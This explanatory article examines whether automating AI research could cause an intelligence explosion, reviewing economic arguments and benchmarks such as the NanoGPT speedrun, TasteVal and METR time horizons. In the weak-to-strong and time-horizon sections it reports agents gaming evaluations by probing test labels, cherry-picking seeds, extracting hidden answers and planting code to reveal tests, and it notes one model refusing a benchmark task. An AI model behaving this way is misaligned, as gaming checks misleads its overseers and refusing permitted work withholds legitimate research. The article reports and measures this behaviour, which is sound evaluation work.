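# Automating AI research: the skills still missing and whether it would cause an intelligence explosion

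## How automated AI research could feed on itself

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the scientific and engineering work that makes AI systems more capable. Researchers at the leading companies already do much of it with the help of models they built earlier. If models came to do all of it, each generation could build the next, and might do so faster as the models improved. A runaway version of this process is called an intelligence explosion. Whether one would happen depends partly on the kinds of work the research involves and partly on what it needs besides thinking.

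### What AI researchers do

A researcher might suspect that a language model would learn more from the same text if the hardest passages came last. Someone has to decide that this idea deserves time and chips ahead of competing ideas, then design a test by choosing the model's size, the texts and the baseline for comparison. Someone also has to write the code and assemble the data. The experiment often runs across many machines while an engineer watches for crashes. If the result is a small improvement, the researcher has to judge whether it is real, whether a bug produced it, and whether it would hold up in a far larger model.

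If the idea survives, it goes into the recipe for a large training run along with many others. A language model is first pretrained, learning by predicting enormous amounts of text, and then fine-tuned to shape its behaviour and improve particular skills. Large runs need supervision, which Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) describe in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* as a matter of rules of thumb and interventions on the fly.

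For *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, the research group Epoch AI asked researchers how they spend their time. Their answers fell into six areas: creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running them, analysing results, communicating, and studying other people's work. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop, divides the work by job title instead. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, rank them, allocate computing power and interpret surprising results. Research engineers write and debug the code, keep experiments running and build the data sets. Their organisation also has to raise money, hire people, and buy or rent hardware and maintain it.

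Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) gives a finer breakdown, with more than sixty tasks, including keeping a large cluster of chips healthy and quick to recover. (O\*NET is a database of American occupations, but its entry for computer scientists is too vague to be much use here.) When models improve on a test, readers can use the list to see which parts of the job the test covers and which it leaves out. However, the list describes research as humans do it. Epoch AI points out that AI systems doing research may never need to write each other memos, and may make progress in ways that look nothing like today's. Research could therefore be fully automated without AI doing every task on the list.

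### More chips, better algorithms, better data

Broadly, AI systems improve because developers use more computation or use it better. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, gives OpenAI's GPT-3 as an example of improvement from more computation, since it was basically a scaled-up GPT-2. More computation can come from a bigger budget or better chips. All other improvements count as "software": changes to the model's structure, the training algorithm, the prompts, or the scaffold, a surrounding program that gives the model tools and memory so it can act as an agent.

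Data falls partly under computation and partly under software. The amount of data tends to rise with computation, because larger models usually train on more of it. But if a model learns more from a cleaner or better-chosen collection of text with the same computation, the improvement counts as software.

Algorithmic efficiency is the amount of AI performance that a given amount of computation produces. Suppose a model needs 1,000 units of computation to reach some score on a test, and a year later, better methods let another model reach the same score with 250. Algorithmic efficiency has risen fourfold, or doubled twice. A developer that still uses 1,000 units now gets performance that would have taken 4,000 under the old methods. If it has also bought twice as many chips, it gets performance that would have taken 8,000. That 8,000 is its effective compute, which is physical computation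 multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Toner and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for the computation needed to bring a model's training error down to a fixed level.

Some advances are hard to express as a saving in computation. For example, OpenAI turned GPT-3.5 into ChatGPT by training it to hold a useful conversation and giving it a simple interface. Forethought's convention is to count a new capability as one doubling of software if it adds as much to the AI's total intellectual output as a doubling of efficiency would. This is reasonable, but the most important improvements are still the hardest to measure.

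### Three uses of compute

An AI company uses its computing power, or compute, in three ways. Training compute builds the model that the company means to use or sell. Experiment compute tests ideas beforehand. Inference compute runs finished models, either for customers or for work inside the company. Popular accounts include only training models and running them for customers, which leaves out a large part of the research.

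Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found that OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, spent most of their R&D compute budgets on work other than the final training of released models. This work included experiments at various scales, generating artificial training data, and training models that were never released. The figures measure spending rather than computation, and experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than a big training run does, so the split in actual computation may be less lopsided. Even so, a company that automated its researchers would have to pay for compute, its largest research expense.

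The three uses of compute also compete with each other. An automated researcher is a running model, so it needs compute for inference as well as for experiments to test its ideas. If the number of chips is fixed, running more researchers leaves fewer chips for experiments. Better software eases this shortage because it can reduce the compute needed to train, test and run models.

### From Good's argument to a software explosion

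The British statistician I. J. Good made the original argument in his 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

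A machine that can design a better machine would not necessarily set off an intelligence explosion, though I. J. Good thought it "unquestionably" would. The new machine might be only slightly better, take ten years to design, or require a new chip factory. More recent arguments are meant to fill these gaps. The most discussed one concerns a software intelligence explosion, which is a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress that comes from better software alone, while the stock of chips stays the same. Nobody expects the stock to stay the same in practice. The definition holds it fixed because new chips take time to design and manufacture, whereas a better algorithm can run on existing chips right away. If better software alone would be enough, slow chip production would not prevent an explosion.

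The argument needs three premises:

1. AI systems can do the research.
2. A shortage of other inputs does not block the extra research.
3. The gains from research outrun the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

Forethought counts AI research as automated once AI could replace any remote R&D worker at a leading AI company. Training a model takes vastly more computation than running one copy of it, so the chips that trained such a system could then run a great many copies at once. But Eth and Davidson acknowledge that the first such systems might have to "think" for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. In that case, even millions of copies would do the work of far fewer human experts.

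The premise about other inputs has drawn the most criticism. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) asked five researchers at leading companies to consider an extreme case in which 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human, replace each employee, giving 900 times as much thinking. The interviews still pointed to compute for experiments as a likely bottleneck, because finding a better algorithm often means running tests that use a lot of compute. In *When AI starts writing itself*, a 2025 article on the news site Transformer, Ege Erdil of the start-up Mechanize doubted that automating research would by itself drive enormous progress, and Davidson agreed that limited compute was the strongest objection to a software explosion. They disagreed about data. Erdil believes that much of the world's detail has to be observed rather than reasoned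 out. Davidson replies that AI companies produce the data relevant to AI research themselves, mainly as records of how their own people do research. That seems right for AI research, but it is little guide to whether the resulting systems would be any good at medicine or manufacturing.

Training time could also slow this process. If each generation of models needs months of pretraining before it can contribute, faster research between training runs can only partly shorten the cycle.

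### A speed-up that lasts and one that fades

The remaining premise, about ideas getting harder to find, determines whether research speeds up once or keeps accelerating. Suppose a company replaces its staff with AI researchers that do ten times as much work, and nothing else limits them. Research would then move at ten times its old pace. If the AI workforce stayed the same, the pace would at best hold steady, and would more likely fall as the easy discoveries ran out. Progress keeps accelerating only if each discovery enlarges or improves the workforce enough to make the next one come sooner.

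Forethought illustrates this with a toy model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month. After a certain number of papers, software efficiency doubles, so the same chips can run twice as many researchers. Each doubling takes more papers than the one before, and the outcome depends on how many more.

| Doubling of efficiency | AI researchers at work | Fizzle: papers needed | Fizzle: months taken | Explosion: papers needed | Explosion: months taken |
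|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

Ideas get harder to find in both cases. In the fizzle, each doubling of efficiency takes three times as many papers as the last, while the workforce only doubles, so progress slows. In the explosion, each doubling takes only half again as many papers, so progress speeds up. The tipping point is a requirement that exactly doubles, which would keep every doubling at two months. Economists of AI express this condition by saying that an explosion needs returns to software research, r, above 1. Taken literally, the explosive case reaches infinite efficiency after eight months, which is physically impossible. At some point the limits of what a fixed set of chips can compute would slow it down. The toy model also assumes that papers need only researchers, so it takes the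 premise about other inputs for granted.

Progress can be dramatic even if it later fizzles out. If automation starts with a big jump in speed, there may be several quick doublings before the slowdown becomes noticeable, and they would come when the systems were already as good as human researchers.

### Partial and full automation

Chan and colleagues describe a range of automation, from a researcher asking a model for hypotheses to teams of artificial researchers carrying out every stage. The AI company Anthropic calls the far end recursive self-improvement, meaning that a system autonomously designs and develops its own successor. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, contrasts this with a future in which AI does most of the work while people still choose the directions and judge the results.

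While people still do some of the work, the steps that have not sped up limit how fast the whole project can go, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If coding takes half of a project's time and becomes instantaneous, the project finishes in half the time, and no further improvement in coding will help. Anthropic reports that as its Claude models wrote more of the company's code, human review of that code became the new bottleneck.

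AI could speed up AI research considerably before it can do all of the work, because an AI that handles most of the tasks frees people to concentrate on the rest. Epoch AI notes that, on some definitions, an intelligence explosion could "start" well before full automation. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, criticised an Anthropic risk report from February 2026 for missing the possibility of substantial acceleration before that point. METR has since published its own assessment of the acceleration of AI R&D at Anthropic, as of October 2026.

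Participants in the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe disagreed about how this would play out. Some expected automation to spread to everything and progress to explode. Others expected it to spread just as far, but thought the research would yield too little to keep the loop going. Some thought a few hard-to-automate tasks would limit the overall pace, as in Amdahl's law. Still others expected the work to keep expanding, so that people would always find new contributions that AI could not yet make. Participants often talked past one another, and evidence helped less than one might hope. One observer may see rapid automation of coding as the start of an explosion, while another concludes only that coding is unusually easy to specify and check, and that automation will soon stall.

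### How easily one input replaces another

Much of this disagreement is about what economists call the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma). It measures how easily one input can replace another.

In a pizzeria with one oven, a second cook speeds things up, and perhaps a third does too, but a tenth only adds to the pile of raw pizzas, because cooks can't do what an oven does. The elasticity of substitution between cooks and ovens is therefore near 0. It is high between a dishwashing machine and a person at the sink, because they do much the same job and an owner who can't afford the machine can hire another person instead.

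More exactly, σ is the percentage by which a business changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. If wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of machines and the business then uses 0.5% more machines per worker, σ is 0.5.

If σ is below 1, increasing one input while the other stays fixed can raise output only up to a limit, whereas at 1 or above there is no limit. In the standard textbook formula, with two equally important inputs that start in balance, multiplying one of them by a hundred raises output tenfold if σ is 1. If σ is 0.5, output nearly doubles, but no further increase in that input can make it fully double. If σ is 0, output does not change.

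The parameter σ measures how easily research labor can substitute for the compute used in experiments. Someone who thinks σ is near 0 expects a million new automated researchers to wait for the same chips. Someone with a higher estimate expects them to get more out of each experiment, for example by catching bugs before a run starts or using small tests to predict the result of a large one. The effect of limited compute is harder to estimate because automated researchers could also write better software, which would reduce the compute each experiment needs.

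The same measure applies between tasks. If AI writes code for almost nothing but people still choose the experiments, the gain depends on how far extra code can make up for the limited supply of human judgement.

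## What models can already do: engineering and experiments with a fixed goal

Models have taken over writing code more completely than any other research task. Anthropic reports that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic previewed its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The 80% figure excludes scripts and experimental code that never reach the codebase. The company's leaders have put Claude's share at 90% or more when those are included.

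Claude's share of the code can overstate its share of the work, though. If an engineer spends a morning deciding what to build and Claude then writes it in ten minutes, every line counts as Claude's. The typical engineer at Anthropic also merges about eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and some of that code does jobs that people would have left undone. In April 2026, for example, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge thought a human would have needed four years to do this, and probably no one would have assigned a person to it.

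How often Claude finishes a task without help is more informative. Anthropic sorts its staff's coding sessions by difficulty. In the hardest group, the problem has no clear specification and the engineer isn't sure what the answer will look like. Claude's success rate on these open-ended tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one of them, a routine upgrade had started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text and access to the cluster, and in about two hours Claude traced the crashes to an obscure debugging flag, reproduced them and confirmed a fix. Anthropic estimates that this would have taken a person two to three days.

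This task was slightly less open-ended than the label suggests, because nobody had to decide whether the crashes were worth fixing and anyone could see when they stopped. The success rate is also uncertain. Another copy of Claude reads each session and judges whether the agent clearly succeeded without needing corrections, and it may miss the same mistakes the agent does. The mix of tasks also changes as people learn what they can safely hand over. A 50-point rise is probably too large for either problem to explain, but the exact figure of 76% is less certain than the upward trend.

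Code that works is also not necessarily good. Many of Anthropic's staff, though not all, think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal to it by mid-2026. According to METR's *Notes*, in March 2026 the maintainers of several software projects would have rejected roughly half of the agent-written changes that had passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real bug reports.

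### Making training code faster

Each time Anthropic releases a model, it tests how much the model can speed up code that trains a small language model on ordinary processors. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again, and the code must still pass a fixed set of correctness tests. Clark's *Automating AI Research* lists the average speed-ups: 2.9 times for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, 16.5 times for Opus 4.5 that November, 30 times for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and 52 times for Claude Mythos Preview in April. A skilled human would need four to eight hours to achieve a 4-times speed-up.

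The test shows a big improvement between models on an identical task, in a part of research where a human used to spend most of a day getting a much smaller speed-up. It doesn't show that Claude is thirteen times as good as a person at this. The human figure is the time needed to reach a modest target, so it is a poor guide to how far the same person would get in a week. Anthropic also warns that the size of the speed-up depends on how much waste the starting code contains, and that real training runs won't speed up by anything like 52 times.

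Clark collects other benchmarks of the same general kind, and most of them have moved quickly.

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Early best score | Later best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Fix a reported bug in a real codebase | About 2% (late 2023) | 93.9% (spring 2026) |
| CORE-Bench, hardest tasks | Rerun the code behind a published paper and report its results | 21.5% (September 2024) | 95.5% (December 2025) |
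| MLE-Bench | Build machine-learning systems for 75 past data-science competitions | 16.9% (October 2024) | 64.4% (February 2026) |

Agents did less well on PostTrainBench, where they have to fine-tune a small language model, fresh from pretraining, for a particular test. In April 2026 the best agents averaged 25% to 28%, while the versions that the small models' own developers had fine-tuned averaged 51%. This comparison is harder than most because professional teams had already put serious effort into those versions.

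### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is useful evidence because it is similarly difficult. In this public contest, which began in May 2024, people compete to train a small language model to a fixed level of error on unseen text as quickly as possible, using eight Nvidia H100 chips. They may change almost anything about how the model learns. Contestants have already removed most of the obvious waste, so an agent that finds a further improvement has found something that many motivated people missed.

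METR (2026) sorted the contest's first 77 records, set through March 2026, by how original each idea was. Together, the records cut training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up. Some records were serious research. The third introduced Muon, a new method for adjusting a model's internal numbers during training, which developers later used in much larger models such as Kimi K2. But METR attributed about 21 of the 31-fold improvement to shallow or moderate ideas, such as moving to a newly released software library.

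Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent alongside a human. METR rated all four as shallow to moderate, though one of the agents found that the compiled code was silently ignoring a setting, a bug that people had overlooked for months. Four records are too few to show that agents have shallower ideas than people, especially since recent human records looked much like them. The teams also did not disclose how many attempts failed, how much computation the agents used or how closely people guided them.

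METR (2026) ran its own experiment, reported in July, with agents built on six models. Each agent started from a record set in March and could spend up to $10,000 over five days. Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%. The apparent gains of two older models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, disappeared when METR timed their code again.

To judge whether 1.5% is a lot, METR estimated what human progress in the contest cost. It interviewed two of the most prolific contestants and had a language model estimate the effort behind the other records. By this estimate, each 1% of improvement took around 16 hours of work, or $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR then calculated each agent's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a human would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value than the human only below that budget. The horizon was $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and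 $2,300 for GPT-5.5, compared with roughly $250,000 worth of human labour in the whole contest.

These horizons depend on an uncertain estimate of human effort. If a 1% improvement takes $1,000 of labour, both fall below $200, and if it takes $10,000, they rise to $14,400 and $9,400. METR also thinks its setup was wasteful, since experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost in most runs, but it doubts that a more economical setup would have achieved a much larger speedup.

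The contest's maintainer reviewed the agents' work and would have accepted about 70% of their ideas. The maintainer's favourite was GPT-5.5's rewrite of the code that feeds text to the chips. Most of the rest was "fiddling with knobs", and some changes worked only for this contest's exact target, such as freezing part of the model once its error was just above that target. Human contestants more often changed the model's design in ways that could help elsewhere.

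Newer models have done better on another track of the contest, which counts training steps instead of seconds and limits which parts of the recipe contestants may change. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), agents based on GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 worked for two weeks, made about 10,000 runs and got down to 2,930 steps, against a human baseline of 2,990. In a later comparison by Prime Intellect, agents began from a recipe that needed 3,290 steps, while the human record stood at 2,600. Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 after nearly nine days, closing 82% of the gap, more than twice the 39% closed by Opus 4.8, a model from the same company. Catching up with known human progress is easier than extending it, so these results are consistent with METR's.

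### A weak teacher and a strong student

An Anthropic project from April 2026 went further by having agents come up with research ideas as well as tune code. The agents worked on a problem in alignment, the study of how to make AI systems behave as people intend. If AI becomes more capable than humans, humans will have to supervise systems whose work they can't fully judge. Researchers study a small version of this problem by having a weak model teach a stronger one.

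In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used two small open models, the stronger with about eight times as many parameters as the weaker. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. The weak model labeled the examples, making many mistakes, and the strong model had to learn from those labels without copying the mistakes.

The score is the share of the performance gap that a method recovers. It equals (S − W) / (C − W), where W is the weak teacher's accuracy, C is the strong model's accuracy when it trains on correct labels, and S is the strong model's accuracy when it learns from the weak teacher. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the strong model could reach 80% with correct labels, a method that gets the strong model to 70% recovers half of the gap.

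Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and recovered 23%. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then spent five days proposing hypotheses, running experiments and sharing results on a forum, and recovered 97%. Their 800 hours of combined work cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

This is an impressive result, but the comparison favours the agents in some ways. Two people have at most 336 hours between them in a week, and these two were tuning existing methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. The agents could also submit as many answers as they liked to the server that held the test labels. As Wen and colleagues acknowledge, this effectively let the agents practise on the test. Some agents tried many random starting points and kept the one that happened to score highest. Some worked out individual test answers by changing one prediction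 at a time and checking whether the score rose.

Agents used cruder tricks on the maths and coding versions of the task. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes one agent that noticed the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right, and so ignored the teacher. Another ran the programs that the model was supposed to judge to see which ones worked. The researchers detected and disqualified these entries, but they had not predicted any of the tricks.

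A fairer test is how well the methods work on problems the agents did not use to develop them. The best method recovered 94% of the gap in maths and 47% in coding, where the human baseline was about half as high. The second-best recovered 75% in maths but made coding worse. When Anthropic tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, the improvement was half a percentage point, too small to distinguish from noise. The researchers tried only one method and suspect they adapted it poorly, but they also found that the agents' ideas tended to depend on quirks of the particular models and data.

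Humans chose the problem, the data and the scoring rule. They also gave each agent a different vague starting direction, such as reweighting the training data. Without those directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, although they still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the humans had. But agents did worse when they had to follow a fixed sequence of research steps, because agents that could plan for themselves ran small tests of an idea before committing to a full experiment.

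The trouble with large models may have been temporary. In August 2026 Anthropic described agents that tried to fix ten kinds of bad behaviour in models, including deception and flattery, and measured how far each fix moved a model towards a perfect score on public benchmarks. In one trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Within 60 hours it closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The trial used a production-grade model from the start, so it avoids the question of whether a trick found on a small model carries over to a large one. People still supplied the benchmarks, and Anthropic did not check whether the gains would survive extensive further training.

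### How long a task can be

Each of the projects so far covers one kind of work. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, an attempt to put many tasks on a common scale by measuring how long they take a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it has a 50% chance of completing.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes tests of models on more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve for how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The curve is p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ), where p is the chance of success, t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and b sets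 how steeply p falls. With a horizon of 12 hours and b equal to 1, a model would complete 80% of three-hour tasks and 20% of 48-hour tasks.

A 12-hour horizon means that a model succeeds about half the time, on average, on tasks that take a human 12 hours. The model is typically several times faster than a human on the tasks it completes. Its success rate also varies between tasks of the same length. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours, and on tasks of about that length it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third and was inconsistent on the rest. The human times come from people who have never seen the project before. An employee who knows the codebase would often be quicker, so an eight-hour horizon covers less than a normal day of that employee's work.

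Even so, the horizon is growing fast. In 2025 METR found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Anthropic now puts the doubling time at roughly four months, with a horizon of about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 two years later. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), presents newer evaluations of public models. Relaying a report by The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

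According to the full title of METR's update, these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". One reason is that when a model completes nearly every task in the collection, the point where its success rate would fall to 50% lies beyond the available data. METR warned in 2026 that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. For Opus 4.6, the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's Ajeya Cotra, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), points out that there are few very long tasks and that their human times are more often guesses. Timing several experts on a month-long task would be slow and expensive. The November update adds longer tasks, which helps more with the shortage of long tasks than with the uncertainty in human times.

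Cheating makes the estimates less reliable. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model sometimes extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer, or planted code in its early submissions to reveal the hidden tests. METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gives a horizon of 11.3 hours, with an interval from 5 to 40 hours. If cheating counts as success, the estimate exceeds 270 hours. The higher estimate includes work the model didn't do, but the lower one may be too low, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly.

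A time horizon also doesn't specify how much an agent may spend on computation. This mattered little when agents got stuck early, before spending much, but it matters more when an agent keeps improving until it has cost as much as a human would. METR therefore proposed expenditure horizons as an alternative for tasks with a continuous score.

### A stated goal and a cheap score

Nearly all of this evidence comes from work where someone has stated the goal and a computer can check progress quickly. A speedrun attempt takes less than two minutes, though contestants have to repeat it because the timings are noisy. In the weak-to-strong project, each fine-tuning run took less than two hours, and the server returned a score on request. Anthropic says it deliberately chose a problem with a single objective measure, and that most alignment problems are much messier.

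Being able to score ideas inexpensively helps agents a great deal because they have less need to know in advance which ones are good. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants of the NanoGPT code, largely by adjusting a few settings, and could choose between them by timing each one. That approach stops working when a single trial is expensive. METR notes that the value of a change to pretraining may not be clear until a developer has spent millions of dollars on a large run. Somebody has to judge beforehand, from small experiments and experience, whether the change is worth the money.

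Performance also drops when the scoring gets closer to what an employer would want. METR found that agents did substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole than when automatic tests scored it. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI gave six models, including those two, real tasks from its staff's work, and none met the standard it sets for employees. Chan and colleagues point out that existing benchmarks mostly test software engineering and do little to measure how well models generate research ideas or decide which to pursue.

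A high score on a fixed goal doesn't show that a model would have chosen a good goal, because a person chose the goal before the test began. In the weak-to-strong project, agents raised the score almost to the maximum, but the researchers ultimately wanted a method that would work on large models. Someone had to notice that a high score might not mean the method would do that, and think of a way to test it. If the agents had been in charge of the whole project, they would have had to question their own result in the same way.

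This may matter less than it seems. Anthropic argues that most AI progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that brilliant new ideas are rare. Many useful goals are also fairly obvious, such as making training cheaper or answers more accurate. METR expects that some work at leading companies can already be scored with little time or compute, including making finished models run more efficiently, and developers often use small training runs as a stand-in for large ones. Wen and colleagues think the main difficulty in alignment research is moving from ideas to measures that agents can safely pursue. If so, people could automate a lot of research by writing better tests, but they would still need to know what a good result looks like.

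## Research taste: choosing experiments and reading their results

Research taste is skill in choosing problems worth pursuing, choosing informative experiments, interpreting the results, and knowing when to stop. It includes knowing what a good result looks like.

A researcher can be good at choosing experiments and bad at reading their results, or the reverse. Suppose a language model's error falls by 0.3% when it is trained on the hardest texts last. Training the same model again from a different random starting point, with no other change, might move the error by 0.5%. A researcher who doesn't check this may spend a month building on a fluke, even though the idea was worth testing. Another may read every result correctly and still waste a month on a question that doesn't matter.

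### Why taste matters more when chips are scarce

Suppose Ana needs 20 experiments to find a better training recipe, Ben needs only 10, and each experiment uses 100 chips for a day. If each researcher has 100 chips, Ana takes 20 days and Ben takes 10. Ana would need 200 chips to keep up, so Ben's better taste is worth as much as a second set of chips. But if each researcher has 2,000 chips, and the experiments don't depend on each other's results, both can run all their experiments at once and finish in a day, so Ben's taste saves money but no time.

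Faster coding doesn't help Ana much when chips are short, because the chips she has are already busy. Mahajan and colleagues' *TastyBench* (2025) argues that taste multiplies the efficiency of compute, because a researcher with taste picks the right experiment to run. In a software intelligence explosion, better taste would be one of the few ways to get more out of a fixed stock of chips.

### TasteVal

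Most tests of research ability mix taste with coding skill. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates them by dividing the work between two agents. The Researcher, which is the agent under test, describes experiments in words and cannot run code for them. The Coder, which is always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on a single H100 chip and reports the results. The Researcher then plans the next experiment, and continues until it has used 40 hours of chip time or five days have passed.

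The benchmark has eight tasks, on subjects such as choosing training data, pretraining language models and making models resist malicious prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep these tasks secret so that solutions don't end up in models' training data, but they published one task that they left out of the benchmark. In it, the Researcher has to choose 500 million tokens (fragments of words) from about 5 billion tokens of messy web text in nine languages, so that a small model trained on them predicts clean text in all nine as well as possible. The pool has 1.2 billion tokens of German but only 12 million of Zulu. In the sample exchange, the Researcher starts with a baseline that gives each language an equal share with no filtering, and repeats the Zulu and Basque text to fill their shares.

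For comparison, Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two attempted each task, with the same Coder and budgets. The experts spent 4 to 16 hours reading the relevant literature beforehand and could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The best human attempt on each task became the baseline.

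The main measure compares how much chip time the expert and the model need to reach the same score. If the expert took all 40 hours to reach a score the model reached in 20, the model has a compute multiplier of 2. If the model took all 40 hours to reach a score the expert reached in 10, the multiplier is 0.25. Jaffe and Sherburn ran each model six times per task and averaged the multipliers. For models far from the expert's level, they made the comparison in stages, through other models of more similar ability.

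Claude Opus 5.5 did best of the 20 models, with a multiplier of 2.3, so it needed less than half the experts' compute. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, mainly because results vary so much between tasks. Opus 5.5 refused to do one of the eight tasks, which made little difference to the figure. The comparison favors the humans in one way, because it sets a model's average attempt against the best human attempt. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including the Coder and the chip, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. Cheating complicated several earlier tests, but an automated auditor found none in the leading models' official submissions here.

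The multiplier's trend may matter more than the 2.3 figure. GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. The best models' multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025, and has doubled about every three months since then (with an interval of 1.7 to 5 months). However, the quality of the final result, measured by how far a model gets with its full 40 hours regardless of speed, has not accelerated. It has doubled about every 14.6 months throughout.

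Both trends can hold because scores tend to rise more slowly as a run goes on, so reaching a slightly better score can take many more hours of compute. A company short of chips would value saving those hours. But it would also want results that its researchers could not have reached at all, and TasteVal gives much less reason to expect a sudden change in those.

Models also still have bad habits. The strongest human contestants used their first experiment to measure how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, an otherwise strong model, rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. It also tended to pack several training runs into one experiment, whereas the humans usually changed one thing at a time. It seldom abandoned an idea partway through.

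More thinking may improve research taste. Jaffe and Sherburn forced Claude Opus 5.0 to keep reasoning between experiments instead of waiting idly for results. It began to write down numerical predictions in advance and conditions for stopping an experiment early. Its multiplier rose by a factor of 1.38, but the interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the improvement could be due to chance.

### What the benchmark leaves out

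TasteVal does not test whether a model can choose a problem worth solving, because every task supplies the problem and a score that usually takes under ten minutes to compute. The experiments all fit on one chip, so the benchmark also does not test whether a model can judge if an idea will still work in a model thousands of times larger.

To see how much the clear score helps, Jaffe and Sherburn hid it on four tasks, so the models had to guess what the final test would measure and build their own test. The multiplier of Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of the older Opus 4.5 from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts never tried this harder version, so the models might compare better with people working under the same conditions. Still, one would expect drops like these if part of the models' apparent taste came from having a reliable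 score to follow.

The benchmark is a weak test of original ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the models' official submissions by how far they departed from published work. Most of the successful ones combined known methods, some changed a known method, and none contained a new one. None of the human submissions contained a new method either. Forty hours on one chip is probably not enough for anyone to show much originality.

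### Detours in real research

Anthropic tested research taste on problems from its own staff's work, which had not been designed to be easy to score. It looked at sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers used Claude on open-ended questions, such as why a training run kept crashing. In 129 of them, it found a point where the researcher took a detour before the session got back on track. Anthropic showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which was shown how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had suggested the better next step.

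Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. Researchers had chosen badly at all 129 moments, so a model could win many of them by suggesting something ordinary. The results therefore don't show that Mythos Preview has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers.

Anthropic also ran the test on 127 moments when the human's next step had been strong, and the models won only about 20% of the time. If the two kinds of moment were equally common in research, a model with win rates of 64% and 20% would win 42% overall. The real mixture could be quite different, and many decisions are neither clearly good nor clearly bad. The judge also knew how the work turned out, which is an imperfect guide to the quality of a decision because a sensible experiment can fail and a poor one can succeed by luck.

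The comparison between models is more reliable because they were all tested on the same moments. A rise of 13 percentage points in about five months suggests that newer models are better at noticing when a line of work is unpromising, or at least at proposing an alternative that another Claude model prefers.

### Picking a winner before running it

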